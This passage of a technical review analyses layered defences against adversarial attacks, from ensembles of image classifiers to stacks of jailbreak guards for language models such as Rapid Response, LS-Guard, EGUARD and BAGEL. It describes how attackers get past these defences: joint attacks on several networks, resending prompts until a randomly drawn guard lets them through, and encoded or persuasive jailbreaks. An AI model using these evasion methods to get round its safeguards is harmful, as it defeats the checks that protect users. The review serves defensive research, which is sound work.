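|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.0004 | 0.02 |
| One suite, used on both versions | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.02 |
| Two suites, one for each version | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
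| Two suites, both used on both versions | 0.005 | 0.0001 | 0.02 |

The shared suite makes the remaining failures more alike than separate suites would. It still halves the joint failure rate, but only because the first version fails less often. When the first version does fail, the second is no more likely to work than before.

Bishop (2015), in *Modeling the Impact of Testing on Diverse Programs*, reached a similar result with a model that counts faults instead of failures. If testing removes faults from both versions in the same order, the fraction of faults they share stays about constant. If the order is random for at least one version, that fraction shrinks in proportion to the faults that remain. The first result assumes that tests don't favour rare or common mistakes. If tests find the rare ones first, the shared fraction rises, because the mistakes that most developers make are left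 over.

The share of faults common to both versions also limits how much a second version can help. When 1% of faults are common and failures are rare, a pair fails about 100 times less often than one version, however reliable the versions become. If versions with a failure rate of 0.0001 failed independently, a pair would fail 10,000 times less often than one. Data from thousands of programming-contest entries showed roughly this plateau, at a factor of about 100.

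Developers may still do better to train every layer on all their red-team data than to split the data between layers. In the last row of the table, both versions get both suites. They fail together no more often than with separate suites, and each is twice as reliable on its own. Popov and Littlewood point out that sharing the suites can be the better choice when tests are hard to create but easy to run. One reason is that a test can reveal a fault that also causes failures on other inputs, and a version never given that test keeps the fault. Attacks that beat a whole stack are probably tests of this kind, since finding one takes a long search but adding it to another layer's training set takes little work. The case for separate data is stronger when attacks are plentiful and training on them is the bottleneck.

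The comparison is harder for layers of different kinds. When versions are written by different methods, the variance in the formula becomes a covariance, which could be negative, so a shared suite could even beat separate ones. Popov and Littlewood did not know when this happens. A probe and a text classifier, such as Cunningham and colleagues', might be such a pair.

Retraining a guard is also less dependable than fixing a line of code. It may fix the miss on the exact prompt but not on a paraphrase, bring back an old miss, or increase false refusals. When repairs are imperfect, Popov and Littlewood's results give only a lower bound on joint failures, and only if repairs never introduce new faults. Shared mistakes do more damage than shared gaps, because teams that all receive the same wrong instruction may all fail on inputs that some would have handled correctly. Similarly, harmful prompts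 labelled harmless in a shared training pool could make every layer miss attacks that some would have caught.

Testers can also compare the versions' outputs and investigate wherever they differ, without needing to know the right answer in advance. This finds joint failures only if the versions give different wrong answers. Popov and Littlewood show that if versions that fail together always give the same wrong answer, the comparison improves each version but not the system.

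Guards that output only "harmful" or "harmless" are always in this worst case, because two guards that miss the same attack both call it harmless. Suppose two guards each miss 100 of 1,000 attacks, 55 of them in common. Comparing their verdicts reveals the 90 attacks that only one guard missed. After developers fix all 90 misses, each guard's miss rate falls from 10% to 5.5% and $\varphi$ rises from 0.5 to 1, but the same 55 attacks still get through both.

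### When an attacker chooses the inputs

The formulas above all average over inputs that arrive with fixed probabilities, an assumption that Salako and Strigini state explicitly. It may be reasonable for radar echoes, but attackers choose what to send. Littlewood and Strigini apply the same mathematics to two intrusion detectors, programs that watch a computer network for break-ins. The probability that both miss the next attack is

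$$\sum_x P(x)\,\theta_A(x)\,\theta_B(x),$$

and the attackers control $P(x)$. In the half-and-half example, they could double the joint rate from 0.0002 to 0.0004 simply by sending only difficult inputs.

That still understates the problem, because $\theta$ describes layers that nobody has built yet. Once two layers exist, a particular prompt either gets past both or doesn't, apart from any randomness in how they run. An attacker who finds one that does can reuse it, and Littlewood and Strigini note that intruders may exploit a newly discovered hole intensively until someone fixes it. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, eight versions failed together on only two inputs in a million, but an attacker who knew those two inputs could send them every time.

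Littlewood and Strigini therefore recommend measuring detectors separately for each type of attack. Suppose guard A misses 20% of role-play prompts and 1% of prompts hidden in code, while guard B misses 1% and 20% respectively. If their misses are independent within each type, 0.2% of prompts of either type get past both guards, so attackers gain nothing by changing the mix. Even without that independence, the joint miss rate for a type can't exceed the lower of the two guards' rates, which is 1% here. These figures cover only the types testers have measured, so attackers who switch to a new type could still defeat both guards.

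The 1% is an average over the role-play prompts that testers happened to collect. An attacker who optimises a role-play prompt against both guards is looking for exceptions to that average, so the bound may fail even for a type of attack that both guards were trained on.

Littlewood and Strigini nevertheless defend using probabilities in security, because defenders don't know what a deliberate attacker will try next or when it will work. One measure they propose is the average time until the first successful intrusion of a new kind. *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, later work by Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini from the same research centre, models the effort an adversary needs. For a stack of safeguards, a comparable measure would be the amount of work a red team must do before finding the first prompt that gets past every layer.

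## Image classifiers trained on each other's adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. The change is often too small for a person to notice, yet an attacker can find one for almost every image if the network has no special defence.

Between 2020 and 2023, researchers tried training image classifiers on each other's adversarial examples. They first reported large gains, but these disappeared under a better attack. The networks were small, but the experiments define exactly what the attacker may do, which most tests of language models don't. In the usual test, the attacker can change each colour value of each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still gets right after such an attack. Most figures below are for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs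 in ten classes.

The standard defence, adversarial training, is a form of own-miss training that attacks a network throughout its training and trains it on the altered images. The attack is usually projected gradient descent (PGD), which shifts an image in small steps that increase the network's loss (a penalty for wrong answers) and pulls the image back whenever it leaves the permitted range. Networks trained this way lose some accuracy on unaltered images and still misclassify about half of the attacked ones.

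### A second network for the first one's failures

*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) adds a second network that learns from the first one's failures. The method, boosted adversarial training, has four steps.

1. Train the first network with adversarial training.
2. Attack the finished network and save the altered images with their correct labels.
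3. Train the second network on these images in the ordinary way, without ever attacking it.
4. For each new input, draw one of the two networks at random and use its answer.

The method resembles AdaBoost, but there is no vote. In the main experiments, the system drew the first network 80% of the time.

The argument for choosing a classifier at random comes from game theory. Pinot and colleagues show that if the defender uses a single fixed classifier and the attacker incurs a small penalty for altering images, the game has no stable outcome. Whenever the defender retrains against the best current attack, a different attack becomes the best one, which is a very simple form of displacement.

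They illustrate the benefit of randomness with a toy example in which an attacker can push eight points across a classifier's boundary. Adversarial training moves the boundary, which prevents five of these attacks but allows four new ones, so seven remain. If the defender instead switches at random between the old boundary and one fitted to the attacks, two of the original eight attacks still always succeed and six succeed half the time. Three new attacks also succeed half the time, so an average of 2 + 3 + 1.5 = 6.5 attacks succeed.

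They prove that mixing any fixed classifier with the best response to the best attack on it lowers the worst-case risk when $q$ is greater than both $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$. Here $q$ is the probability of drawing the first classifier, and $\lambda$ is the attacker's penalty for altering one input, on a scale where a certain mistake is worth 1. Because $q > 1-\lambda$, an alteration that fools only the second classifier gains the attacker $1-q$ on average, which is less than the penalty $\lambda$, so the attacker has no reason to make it. The second classifier's own weaknesses are therefore harmless in the theorem. In the PGD experiments, altering an image carries no penalty, so this protection disappears. The theorem also requires an exact best response, which training a network only approximates.

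Pinot and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 0.55 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.42 for adversarial training alone. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 0.40 and 0.26. Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images fell only from 0.83 to 0.80.

Defences that relied on randomness already had a poor record. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes one that randomly rescaled and padded each image and failed once the attack optimised over the whole range of random changes. Pinot and colleagues therefore gave their attack both networks and the exact probability of each being chosen, and ran it for five times as many steps as in training.

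### Why the attack underestimated the risk

In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) found a flaw in this adaptive version of PGD. The attack follows the gradient of the average loss, and when two networks have different weaknesses, that direction may lead to an image that fools neither.

A simplified version of their counterexample has two classifiers with scores $1 + x$ and $1 - x$, where a positive score is correct. The attacker starts at $x = 0$ and may move $x$ by up to 2 in either direction. Moving to $x = 2$ lowers the second score to −1, so a system that picks either classifier with equal probability is wrong half the time. But the slopes of the two scores cancel at $x = 0$, so the attack never moves.

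A random starting point would get the attack out of this trap, but it didn't help against real networks. With ten random restarts, the measured robust accuracy of one pair was 62.95%, compared with 61.10% for the plain attack. From the restarts, the attack keeps the image with the highest average loss, which may not be the one that fools the networks most often.

Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack, ARC, attacks the networks one at a time, starting with the one the system is most likely to draw. For each network, it estimates the shortest way across the decision boundary and adds a step in that direction to the alteration so far. It keeps the step only if the system's expected accuracy does not rise. Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that, for linear classifiers that all get the original input right, ARC finds a successful alteration whenever one exists, which adaptive PGD does not always do.

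They then trained pairs with boosted adversarial training and attacked them both ways. The figures are robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent:

| Type of network | One adversarially trained network, PGD | Random pair, adaptive PGD | Random pair, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 45.66 | 61.10 | 40.71 |
| MobileNetV1 | 49.23 | 59.27 | 44.59 |
| VGG-16 | 49.02 | 57.82 | 42.93 |
| ResNet-18 | 51.73 | 61.61 | 47.43 |
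| WideResNet-28-4 | 51.88 | 63.86 | 48.65 |

An apparent gain of 9 to 15 points became a loss of 3 to 6 points, partly because ARC is also somewhat stronger against single networks. Under ARC, the single ResNet-20 scores 42.36%, less than two points above the pair. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the pair scored higher than the single network under ARC, at 52.01% to 49.01%. The re-evaluation therefore provides much stronger evidence against the large gain than it does that a pair is worse than one network.

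The underlying problem was the second network's weakness against attacks on itself. It resisted attacks on the first network very well, as intended, but the ResNet-20 version's accuracy fell from 77.64% on unaltered images to 0% when it was attacked directly.

Given that 0%, simple arithmetic would have exposed the problem without ARC. In the re-evaluation, the system drew the first network about 90% of the time. Plain PGD fools that network on 54.34% of images, where the second network can add at most 0.1 × 0.5434 = 0.054 to the pair's accuracy. On the other 45.66%, the attacker can fool the second network instead, so the first contributes 0.9 × 0.4566 = 0.411. The pair's robust accuracy is therefore at most about 46.5%, even if no alteration fools both networks. That is barely better than the first network's 45.66% alone and far below the 61.10% measured with adaptive PGD.

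### Boosting against the whole ensemble

In their follow-up, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out when a random draw helps at all. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the shares of images on which an attacker can fool each of two networks. Let $s$ be the share on which the attacker can fool either network, but never both with the same alteration. A random draw beats the better network exactly when

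$$s > |r_1 - r_2|.$$

The best choice is then to draw both equally often, and the attacker succeeds at a rate of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(r_1 + r_2 - s).$$

If an attacker can fool each network on the same half of the images, but never both with the same alteration, the attacker's success rate against a random draw is 0.25. A random draw between two networks can at best halve the risk of the worse one. The original pairs had little chance of meeting the condition, because $r_2$ was 1. For the ResNet-20 pair, $s$ would have had to exceed 0.457, and it could be at most 0.543. Nearly every image on which the first network could be fooled would therefore have had to need a different alteration to fool the second. Dbouk and Shanbhag note that a large $s$ is very hard to achieve in practice, because alterations that fool one network often fool others.

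The formula favours networks that are individually strong and different from each other. The new training method, BARRE, is designed to produce both qualities. The first network gets ordinary adversarial training. Each later network starts as a copy of the one before and trains on attacks against the whole ensemble, including itself. During this training, the algorithm periodically recalculates how often to draw each member. Because the new network is one of the targets, it has to develop some defence of its own.

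Under ARC, a single ResNet-20 scored 41.99% on CIFAR-10 and an ensemble of five trained with BARRE scored 47.35%. As a control, Dbouk and Shanbhag gave five networks ordinary adversarial training from different random starting weights. A random draw from these scored 45.77%, so about 70% of the gain over the single network was achievable without information about where the other networks failed. BARRE beat this control by 0.2 to 1.8 points across three types of network and two data sets.

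### DVERGE and the difference between transfer and protection

*DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) trains an ensemble of networks simultaneously, each on the others' weaknesses. It is meant to avoid the loss of accuracy on unaltered images that adversarial training causes. The method is based on the idea that networks rely partly on fragile patterns in images, which help with classification but which an attacker can change without a person noticing. Adversarial training forces a network to give up these patterns, whereas DVERGE lets each network keep some of them as long as the networks rely on different ones.

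Take a photograph $x$ of a cat and a photograph $x_s$ of a ship. DVERGE alters the ship, within the permitted range $\epsilon$, until a hidden layer of network $j$ responds to it as nearly as possible as it does to the cat:

$$x'_j = \arg\min_z \lVert f_j(z) - f_j(x)\rVert_2^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \lVert z - x_s\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon,$$

where $f_j$ is the output of that hidden layer. The result still looks like a ship, but network $j$ will tend to call it a cat. Every other network $i$ then trains to give it the ship's label $y_s$, by minimising

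$$\sum_{j \ne i} L_i(x'_j, y_s),$$

where $L_i$ is the loss of network $i$. All the networks first train on unaltered images. After that, each of them takes one training step per batch on the images that mislead the others. The algorithm picks a new hidden layer at random in each pass through the data, so that the networks don't adjust to one layer only. In use, the ensemble averages the probabilities that its members assign to each class.

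Network $i$ never trains on the images that mislead it, so this is a pure form of cross-miss training. Yang and colleagues designed it mainly for transfer attacks, in which the attacker can't see the ensemble and must develop the attack on a substitute network. They recommend adding adversarial training when the attacker has full access to the ensemble.

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) tested three published DVERGE networks on each other's adversarial examples and found that each network correctly classified about 87% of the images that PGD had altered to fool another. The transfer rate was therefore about 13%, and the networks would probably have misclassified some of those images even without the alterations. By this measure, DVERGE decorrelated the networks' failures very well.

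Each network failed completely when attacked directly with PGD. Choosing one of the three at random gave a robust accuracy of 43.36% against adaptive PGD, about the same as a single adversarially trained network. The ARC attack lowered the random ensemble's robust accuracy to 14.88%.

An attacker who targeted only one of the three networks would reduce the system's accuracy to about 2/3 × 0.87 = 0.58. ARC reduced it to 14.88%, which means its alterations fooled an average of 2.55 of the three networks. Since the remaining images fooled at most two networks each, at least 55% must have fooled all three. By contrast, an alteration made for one network fools both of the others at most about 13% of the time.

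These figures are compatible because many different alterations can fool the same network. A search that considers only network A returns one of them, which has a 13% chance of also fooling network B. If an attacker could find ten such alterations and their chances were independent, the probability that at least one would fool both networks would be $1 - 0.87^{10} \approx 0.75$. A joint search looks directly for alterations that fool both. Low transfer therefore protects against attackers who can't see or query the other networks, but it is little evidence of protection against those who can.

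The 14.88% comes from drawing one network at random, while DVERGE normally averages its networks' probabilities. If three networks give three different wrong answers, their average can still be right, so ARC's result does not directly measure the ensemble as Yang and colleagues designed it. However, Dbouk and Shanbhag found the same contrast in ensembles from two other diversity methods, ADP and TRS, whose members resisted attacks on each other but not attacks on themselves.

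### Random choice, averaging and blocking

A stack in which any layer can block works differently from a random draw or an average. Suppose two detectors face 1,000 harmful inputs, which an attacker may disguise. The attacker can fool both detectors with the same disguise on 200 inputs. On another 300, the attacker can fool either detector but needs a different disguise for each. On the remaining 500, the attacker can fool neither.

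| Arrangement | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| One detector alone | 500 |
| Random draw, one attempt per input | 350 on average |
| Random draw, unlimited attempts | 500 |
| Average of the two scores | 200 to 500 |
| Either detector can block | 200 |

Repeated attempts matter more for chatbots than in the image tests, which count one expected result per image. If a chatbot picked a guard at random for each request, a user could resend the same prompt until it picked one that let the prompt through. A few attempts would remove nearly all the benefit of the second guard. Resending the prompt does not help against two fixed detectors that both have to approve it.

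An average depends on how confident the detectors are. If one gives a disguised input a 60% probability of being harmful and the other gives it 5%, the average is 32.5% and the input passes a 50% threshold, although the first detector was right. An average can therefore be worse than either of its members. If an attacker can fool only detector A on 300 inputs and only detector B on 300 others, the average may fail on all 600, while a stack would block them all. Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that a random draw is never worse than its worst member and note that averaging has no such guarantee. Averaging is still competitive in practice. Ensembles of four networks trained by a method called MRBoost were about as robust as BARRE's, but had to run all four networks on every image.

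The best training method also depends on whether the ensemble averages its networks' outputs or draws one network at random. MRBoost builds ensembles for averaging. When Dbouk and Shanbhag instead drew at random from an MRBoost ensemble of five MobileNetV1 networks, the best policy never drew the fifth network.

Training on other layers' failures should help a stack more than it helped these ensembles. If an input fools two detectors at once, and training changes them so that fooling each one takes a different alteration, a stack will stop that attack, while a detector picked at random will stop it only half the time on average. The stack will also refuse more harmless inputs by mistake, and it would still have the weakness that ARC exposed in DVERGE. If an attacker can alter at least 55% of images to fool three networks at once, many attacks will still get past a stack of all three, except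 where the networks reveal the attack by disagreeing about the wrong label.

### Ensemble defences in 2025 and 2026

Research on image ensembles still concentrates on making networks differ. *Learning from Peers* (2025) divides ensemble adversarial training into two main directions: promoting diversity in the networks' outputs and reducing the transfer of attacks between them. Most of the defences listed in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026), including DVERGE, pursue one of these aims.

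However, diversity can conflict with the robustness of individual networks. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) tested a limit on how strongly a network's output can react to small changes in its input. A tighter limit made each network more robust by itself but also made the networks more alike. More attacks then transferred between them, which held back the ensemble's robustness. A training method called LOTOS reduces this transfer. Its reported gains are against random noise and black-box attacks, where the attacker can't see inside the networks, so they don't show how it would perform against a joint attack with full access.

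*CEAR* (2026) combines diversity training with certified defences, which guarantee for a given image that no alteration below a certain size changes the answer. The guarantee doesn't depend on choosing the right attack, so it avoids the mistake that adaptive PGD caused, though only for alterations within the certified size. *CEAR* also tests transfer separately, by attacking one network at a time and measuring the effect on the others. A good result on that test is the same kind of evidence as DVERGE's 87%.

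Attackers without access to the defended system can still make joint attacks by attacking several substitute networks together. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review, reports that such attacks consistently transferred better to convolutional networks, the type used in all the experiments above, while their success against transformers varied more. Attacks that used several versions of a single network as substitutes tended to do worse because the versions were too similar. These findings give some support to building layers in different ways, as Littlewood and Miller's model of software versions would suggest, but they also mean that attackers benefit from using diverse substitutes.

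The variety of training attacks also matters. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) tests deepfake image detectors trained on adversarial examples from several attack methods. Leaving any one method out of the training raised attack success in every scenario tested. Training on the other methods evidently gave only partial protection against the missing one, so displacement remains possible even when a detector has trained on several kinds of attack.

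## Guards fitted to what the model and other guards let through

The networks in the image experiments all had the same task, but a guard does different work from the language model it protects, which leaves the guard more room to specialise in what the model gets wrong. Since 2024, researchers have built several guards this way. They differ mainly in whether their training data comes from failures of the whole stack, the protected model or other guards.

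### One example of each new jailbreak

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) accept that some jailbreaks will succeed and try to shorten how long each one works. Their stack has an input guard and a model, and they repair it in four steps.

1. Someone finds a jailbreak that got past both layers. Peng and colleagues assume that a review can recognise the harmful answer afterwards, though not in time to stop it.
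2. A language model summarises the trick in the example and writes about 1,000 new prompts that apply it to other harmful requests.
3. The guard trains on these prompts and an equal number of harmless ones, which come from WildChat.
4. Developers reset the guard's threshold so that the stack's refusal rate stays the same.

The starting examples are residual attacks, as in shared-pool training, but only the guard trains on them.

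Peng and colleagues tested this with six jailbreak strategies on three models: GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. After one example of each strategy, attack success fell by an average of 99.6% on new attacks of the same kind and by 93.6% on variants that the guard had not trained on. But these variants were fairly similar to the training attacks. For example, the guard trained on requests in a Caesar cipher and then had to recognise requests in Morse code. No test left out a whole strategy, so the results don't show how well the guard would work against a strategy it hadn't trained on.

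Peng and colleagues tested a cruder defence, in which a language model wrote text-matching rules for each jailbreak and its imitations. From a single example, these rules also cut attack success more than 15-fold on familiar strategies, but they lost much more of their effect than the retrained guard did when the wording or format changed. When the retrained guard trained only on repeated copies of the original examples, attack success across both test sets averaged 12%, compared with about 1.3% when it had 1,000 imitations per strategy.

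Peng and colleagues measured how often attacks got past both the guard and the model, which is a joint miss rate. The model and the test attacks stayed the same, so the model's own miss rate did too. The drop in attack success must therefore come from the guard's conditional miss rate, which is good evidence that the guard improved on the attacks that the model lets through. This result doesn't show that the two layers' failures became less correlated, because attack success doesn't measure what the guard misses among the attacks that the model refuses.

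Some of the imitations weren't attacks. For example, when Peng and colleagues prompted the language model to write a jailbreak about making a bomb from household items, it wrote a request for a household device that gives a warning signal in an emergency. The final training set still had about 1,000 imitations per strategy, which suggests that they removed few such cases. AdaBoost would amplify this kind of label noise, but here the doubtful prompts get no extra weight. It is also debatable whether a guard should let a harmless request through if it comes wrapped in jailbreak instructions.

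The test attacks came from a set generated in advance, whereas the attacker in *DARWIN* keeps developing new strategies. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how the repair works might exploit it. Such attackers could, for instance, favour tricks that the language model imitates badly. The approach also depends on being able to tolerate the first few successful attacks, which may not be possible if a single answer can cause serious harm.

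*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) updates a guard without first finding a successful jailbreak. The guard, a small classifier built on GPT-2, measures how far a prompt's internal representation lies from those of its training prompts, and a prompt beyond a set distance triggers an update. The guard needed a median of two update steps to reach its best performance against a new attack, compared with four for Llama Guard, Meta's widely used guard model.

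AdaptiveGuard therefore trains on prompts that are unfamiliar to the guard, whether or not the model would have refused them. This can help with encoded attacks. Llama Guard caught 72% of a set of plainly worded harmful prompts but only 12% of the same prompts in Base64, a simple text encoding. However, an attack in ordinary prose that resembles the training data triggers no update, even if it gets past every layer, so the guard would not learn from attackers who went back to such prompts.

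### A guard for each model's own weaknesses

*LS-Guard* (Liang and Liao, 2026) collects the protected model's failures separately. It puts the same harmful questions from Aegis 2.0, a public collection of red-team conversations, to six models and saves the replies. Three other language models then judge, as a jury, each question together with its reply and label the exchange either safe or in breach of a particular rule. A question about money laundering can therefore count as safe for a model that refuses it and unsafe for one that answers it. Human reviewers checked 100 of these labels and found 94.5% of them correct, though the reviewers agreed with each other only moderately.

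The guard is a version of Llama 3 8B that trains on these labelled exchanges. Its original weights stay fixed, and all the learning takes place in adapters, small sets of additional weights. A central adapter trains on the exchanges of all six models, and each protected model also has an adapter that trains only on its own. When the guard protects model $m$, a layer with the fixed weights $W$ turns an input $x$ into

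$$Wx + \gamma\, C(x) + (1-\gamma)\, S_m(x),$$

where $C$ is the central adapter and $S_m$ the one for that model. The guard worked best with $\gamma$ at around 0.7, so the general adapter counted for more than the specific one.

During training, a penalty also pushes the adapters apart. If $\Delta_i$ is the change that adapter $i$ makes to the weights, the penalty is

$$\sum_{i<j} \lVert \Delta_i^\top \Delta_j \rVert_F^2.$$

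It is zero when the changes that any two adapters make to a layer's output are at right angles. This keeps the adapters from duplicating one another, but it doesn't make the guard's misses less correlated with the model's, because only the labels connect the guard to the model's failures.

Liang and Liao report F1, which combines precision $P$, the share of flagged inputs that are harmful, with recall $R$, the share of harmful inputs that the guard flags:

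$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

The table compares LS-Guard with AegisGuard, a general guard that was the strongest competitor for most of the models. The last column shows LS-Guard with only its central adapter.

| Protected model | AegisGuard | LS-Guard | LS-Guard, central adapter only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.870 | 0.890 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.880 | 0.883 | 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.868 | 0.876 | 0.86 |
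| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.969 | 0.960 | 0.94 |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.975 | 0.978 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 0.971 | 0.974 | 0.95 |

LS-Guard beats AegisGuard by only about 0.005 on average, and it does worse for Claude. The model-specific adapters add about 0.02 on average, but without them LS-Guard doesn't beat AegisGuard for any of the six models. Much of the adapters' gain therefore makes up for a weaker general guard.

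The gains over guards that Liang and Liao used without further training are much larger but harder to interpret. WildGuard, one of these guards, had an F1 of 0.819 for GPT-3.5 and only 0.249 for Claude. Claude may have refused most of the harmful questions and WildGuard flagged them anyway, which counts as a false alarm under the jury's labels. If a model answers one in seven harmful questions and a guard flags all of them, F1 is 0.25. Blocking a harmful request that the model would have refused does users no harm, so gaps of this kind would overstate the benefit of a fitted guard.

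On three other data sets, LS-Guard beat AegisGuard by 0.012 to 0.043 when protecting GPT-3.5, Llama 3 or Mistral. Liang and Liao had profiled every protected model in the reported comparisons, so the results don't show whether the central adapter would help protect a new model. When a protected model changes, Liang and Liao suggest profiling it again and retraining only its own adapter.

Liang and Liao's guard can judge either a user's request or a model's reply. If a guard judges only requests and has learned to pass the ones that the model refuses, a model update could create new misses. Suppose the model refuses 900 of 1,000 harmful requests, and the guard blocks 90 of the other 100 but passes all 900. Only 10 get past both layers, and $\varphi$ is about −0.94, close to the lowest possible value. If an update then makes the model answer 50 of the 900, the guard passes those as well, and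 the joint misses rise from 10 to 60. A guard that also reads the replies could still catch the new harmful answers.

LS-Guard's evaluation comes close to measuring joint misses. If the unsafe test cases are exchanges in which the model gave a harmful reply, they are exactly the model's misses, and the guard's conditional miss rate is $1-R$, where $R$ is its recall. But Liang and Liao don't report recall separately. For GPT-3.5, the F1 of 0.890 is consistent with any recall from about 0.80 to 1, so the conditional miss rate could be anywhere from 0 to about 20%. They also didn't run an attacker against the finished guard, and they used a fixed list of profiling questions, so the profile covers only the weaknesses those questions exposed.

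### Boosting the verdicts of five guards

*DUALBREACH* (Huang, Xiu and colleagues, 2025) uses boosting to combine the verdicts of existing, unmodified guards. Its system, EGUARD, runs Llama Guard 3, NVIDIA NeMo, Guardrails AI and the moderation services of OpenAI and Google. Each labels a prompt 1 for unsafe or 0 for safe.

The training set has 4,000 labeled prompts. If Llama Guard 3 classifies a prompt correctly, it gets all the initial weight for that prompt. If it is wrong, the other four guards share the weight equally. EGUARD then fits 100 small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors that remain after the earlier ones. For a new prompt, the trees take the five guards' verdicts as input, and the trees' combined output determines the decision.

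The guards never change, and their five yes-or-no verdicts can form only $2^5 = 32$ patterns. EGUARD has to treat all prompts with the same pattern alike, however many trees it uses. If 300 of 1,000 attacks and 950 of 1,000 harmless prompts get five "safe" verdicts, EGUARD can either pass that pattern and miss the 300 attacks, or block it and refuse the 950 harmless prompts. In Freund and Schapire's table of mistakes, the 300 attacks are columns in which every row has a 1, so no reweighting of the rows can correct those mistakes.

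A rule that blocks a prompt whenever any guard flags it would catch everything except those 300 attacks. As long as EGUARD passes prompts that all five guards mark safe, it can't catch more than this rule does. It can only reduce false refusals, for example by learning that one guard's verdict is unreliable when the other four disagree. Huang and colleagues cite false refusals as a drawback of the simpler rule, but they compare EGUARD with Llama Guard 3 only on attack success, so it isn't clear what EGUARD's trees gain over that rule.

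The improvement over Llama Guard 3 alone was substantial for some attacks and small for others. On Do-Not-Answer, a collection of questions that a model should refuse, these shares of harmful prompts got past each system:

| Attack | Llama Guard 3 | EGUARD |
|---|---|---|
| None (original question) | 57% | 41% |
| GCG | 36% | 9% |
| PRP | 51% | 31% |
| COLD-Attack | 55% | 30% |
| PAP | 93% | 87% |
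| DualBreach | 100% | 100% |

Huang and colleagues attribute the gains to broader coverage, because Llama Guard 3 mainly covers a predefined list of harms and the other guards detect some harms outside it. The broader coverage did little against PAP, which puts harmful requests into persuasive language. It did nothing here against DualBreach, Huang and colleagues' own attack, which optimises prompts to get past both guards and the model. On two other benchmarks, DualBreach still got 90% and 74% of its prompts past EGUARD.

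These figures count all prompts that get past the guards, including any that a protected model would have refused, so they don't measure how often the guards and a model fail together. Huang and colleagues also don't specify whether they optimised new attacks against EGUARD. If they reused prompts optimised against Llama Guard 3 alone, an attacker who targeted the combination would probably do better. To close the gap, at least one of the five guards would have to be trained on prompts that all five let through. Developers can retrain Llama Guard 3, whose weights are public, but not the moderation services that OpenAI and Google run.

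### A new classifier for each new attack

BAGEL responds to a new type of attack by adding a guard and leaving the old ones unchanged, which avoids the risk that a guard forgets an old attack while learning a new one. Each guard in the ensemble starts as a copy of Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier from Meta with 86 million parameters, and trains on one data set.

*Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (Hassan, Ni and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 of 0.92 for BAGEL with five members per decision. In this version, a random forest router picked the member that seemed best suited to the prompt, and BAGEL drew the other four at random. The paper also reports that performance held up over nine successive updates.

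A later version under the same title gives much lower figures. In it, Hassan, Khan and colleagues (2026) draw all the members at random, or let a small language model choose one of them. BAGEL shifts each selected member's score so that the member's own threshold lies at 0.5, averages the scores and flags the prompt if the average exceeds 0.5. The test prompts come from five sources that no member trained on:

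| Detector | Attacks missed | Harmless prompts flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL, five random members | 34.2% | 30.7% | 0.757 |
| BAGEL, one routed and two random members | 32.5% | 28.8% | 0.772 |
| ShieldGemma, 2 billion parameters | 43.1% | 6.8% | 0.717 |
| Flagging every prompt | 0% | 100% | 0.886 |

The router changed between the versions, so the drop from 0.92 only partly measures how BAGEL copes with unfamiliar sources. F1 is also a poor guide, as the last row shows. Attacks made up 79% of the test prompts, so missing attacks lowers the score far more than flagging harmless prompts does. ShieldGemma, a guard model from Google, has a lower F1 than BAGEL but flags less than a quarter as many harmless prompts. Hassan and colleagues point out that at least 19% of the harmless prompts deliberately imitate jailbreaks, so ordinary users would probably trigger fewer false alarms. They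 also note that developers can raise the thresholds, but BAGEL would then miss more attacks.

Using more members helped only moderately. F1 rose from 0.710 with one random member to 0.757 with five and 0.764 with all nine. This suggests that the members often fail on the same prompts, which would be expected because all nine are copies of the same base classifier, but Hassan and colleagues don't measure how much the members' misses overlap. Each member's training data comes from a whole data set, including attacks that the existing members already catch, so the members specialise in different data but aren't trained specifically on one another's misses.

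To simulate a new attack, Hassan and colleagues trained a tenth member on WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreaks, and tested the ensemble on separate prompts from the same collection. With the router choosing a single member, F1 rose from 0.70 to 0.92. But 2,000 of the 2,210 test prompts were attacks, so flagging every prompt would have scored 0.95. The new member may well have learned to recognise the attacks, but F1 alone can't rule out that it mainly flagged more prompts, harmless ones included.

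The gain shrank when BAGEL averaged over more members, because members that had never trained on such prompts diluted the new one's score. Users can also resend a prompt until the random draw leaves out the new member, which happens half the time when five members are drawn from ten. The router can prevent this by always including the right specialist, but only if it identifies the type of attack, which an attacker could also try to disguise.

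Hassan and colleagues tested BAGEL without a protected model or an adaptive attacker, so its effect on joint misses is unknown. They also tested it on conversations that spread a harmful request over several turns, a format no member had trained on. When five random members read the whole conversation, up to a length limit, BAGEL missed 10.6% of the attacks but flagged 74.8% of the harmless conversations. Training members on the new format might reduce those false alarms, but each new member needs a large set of examples, and attackers can keep using the format until developers have collected one. The imitations in *Rapid Response* could shorten that delay because they require only one successful attack.

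## Guards retrained each round on attacks that got past them

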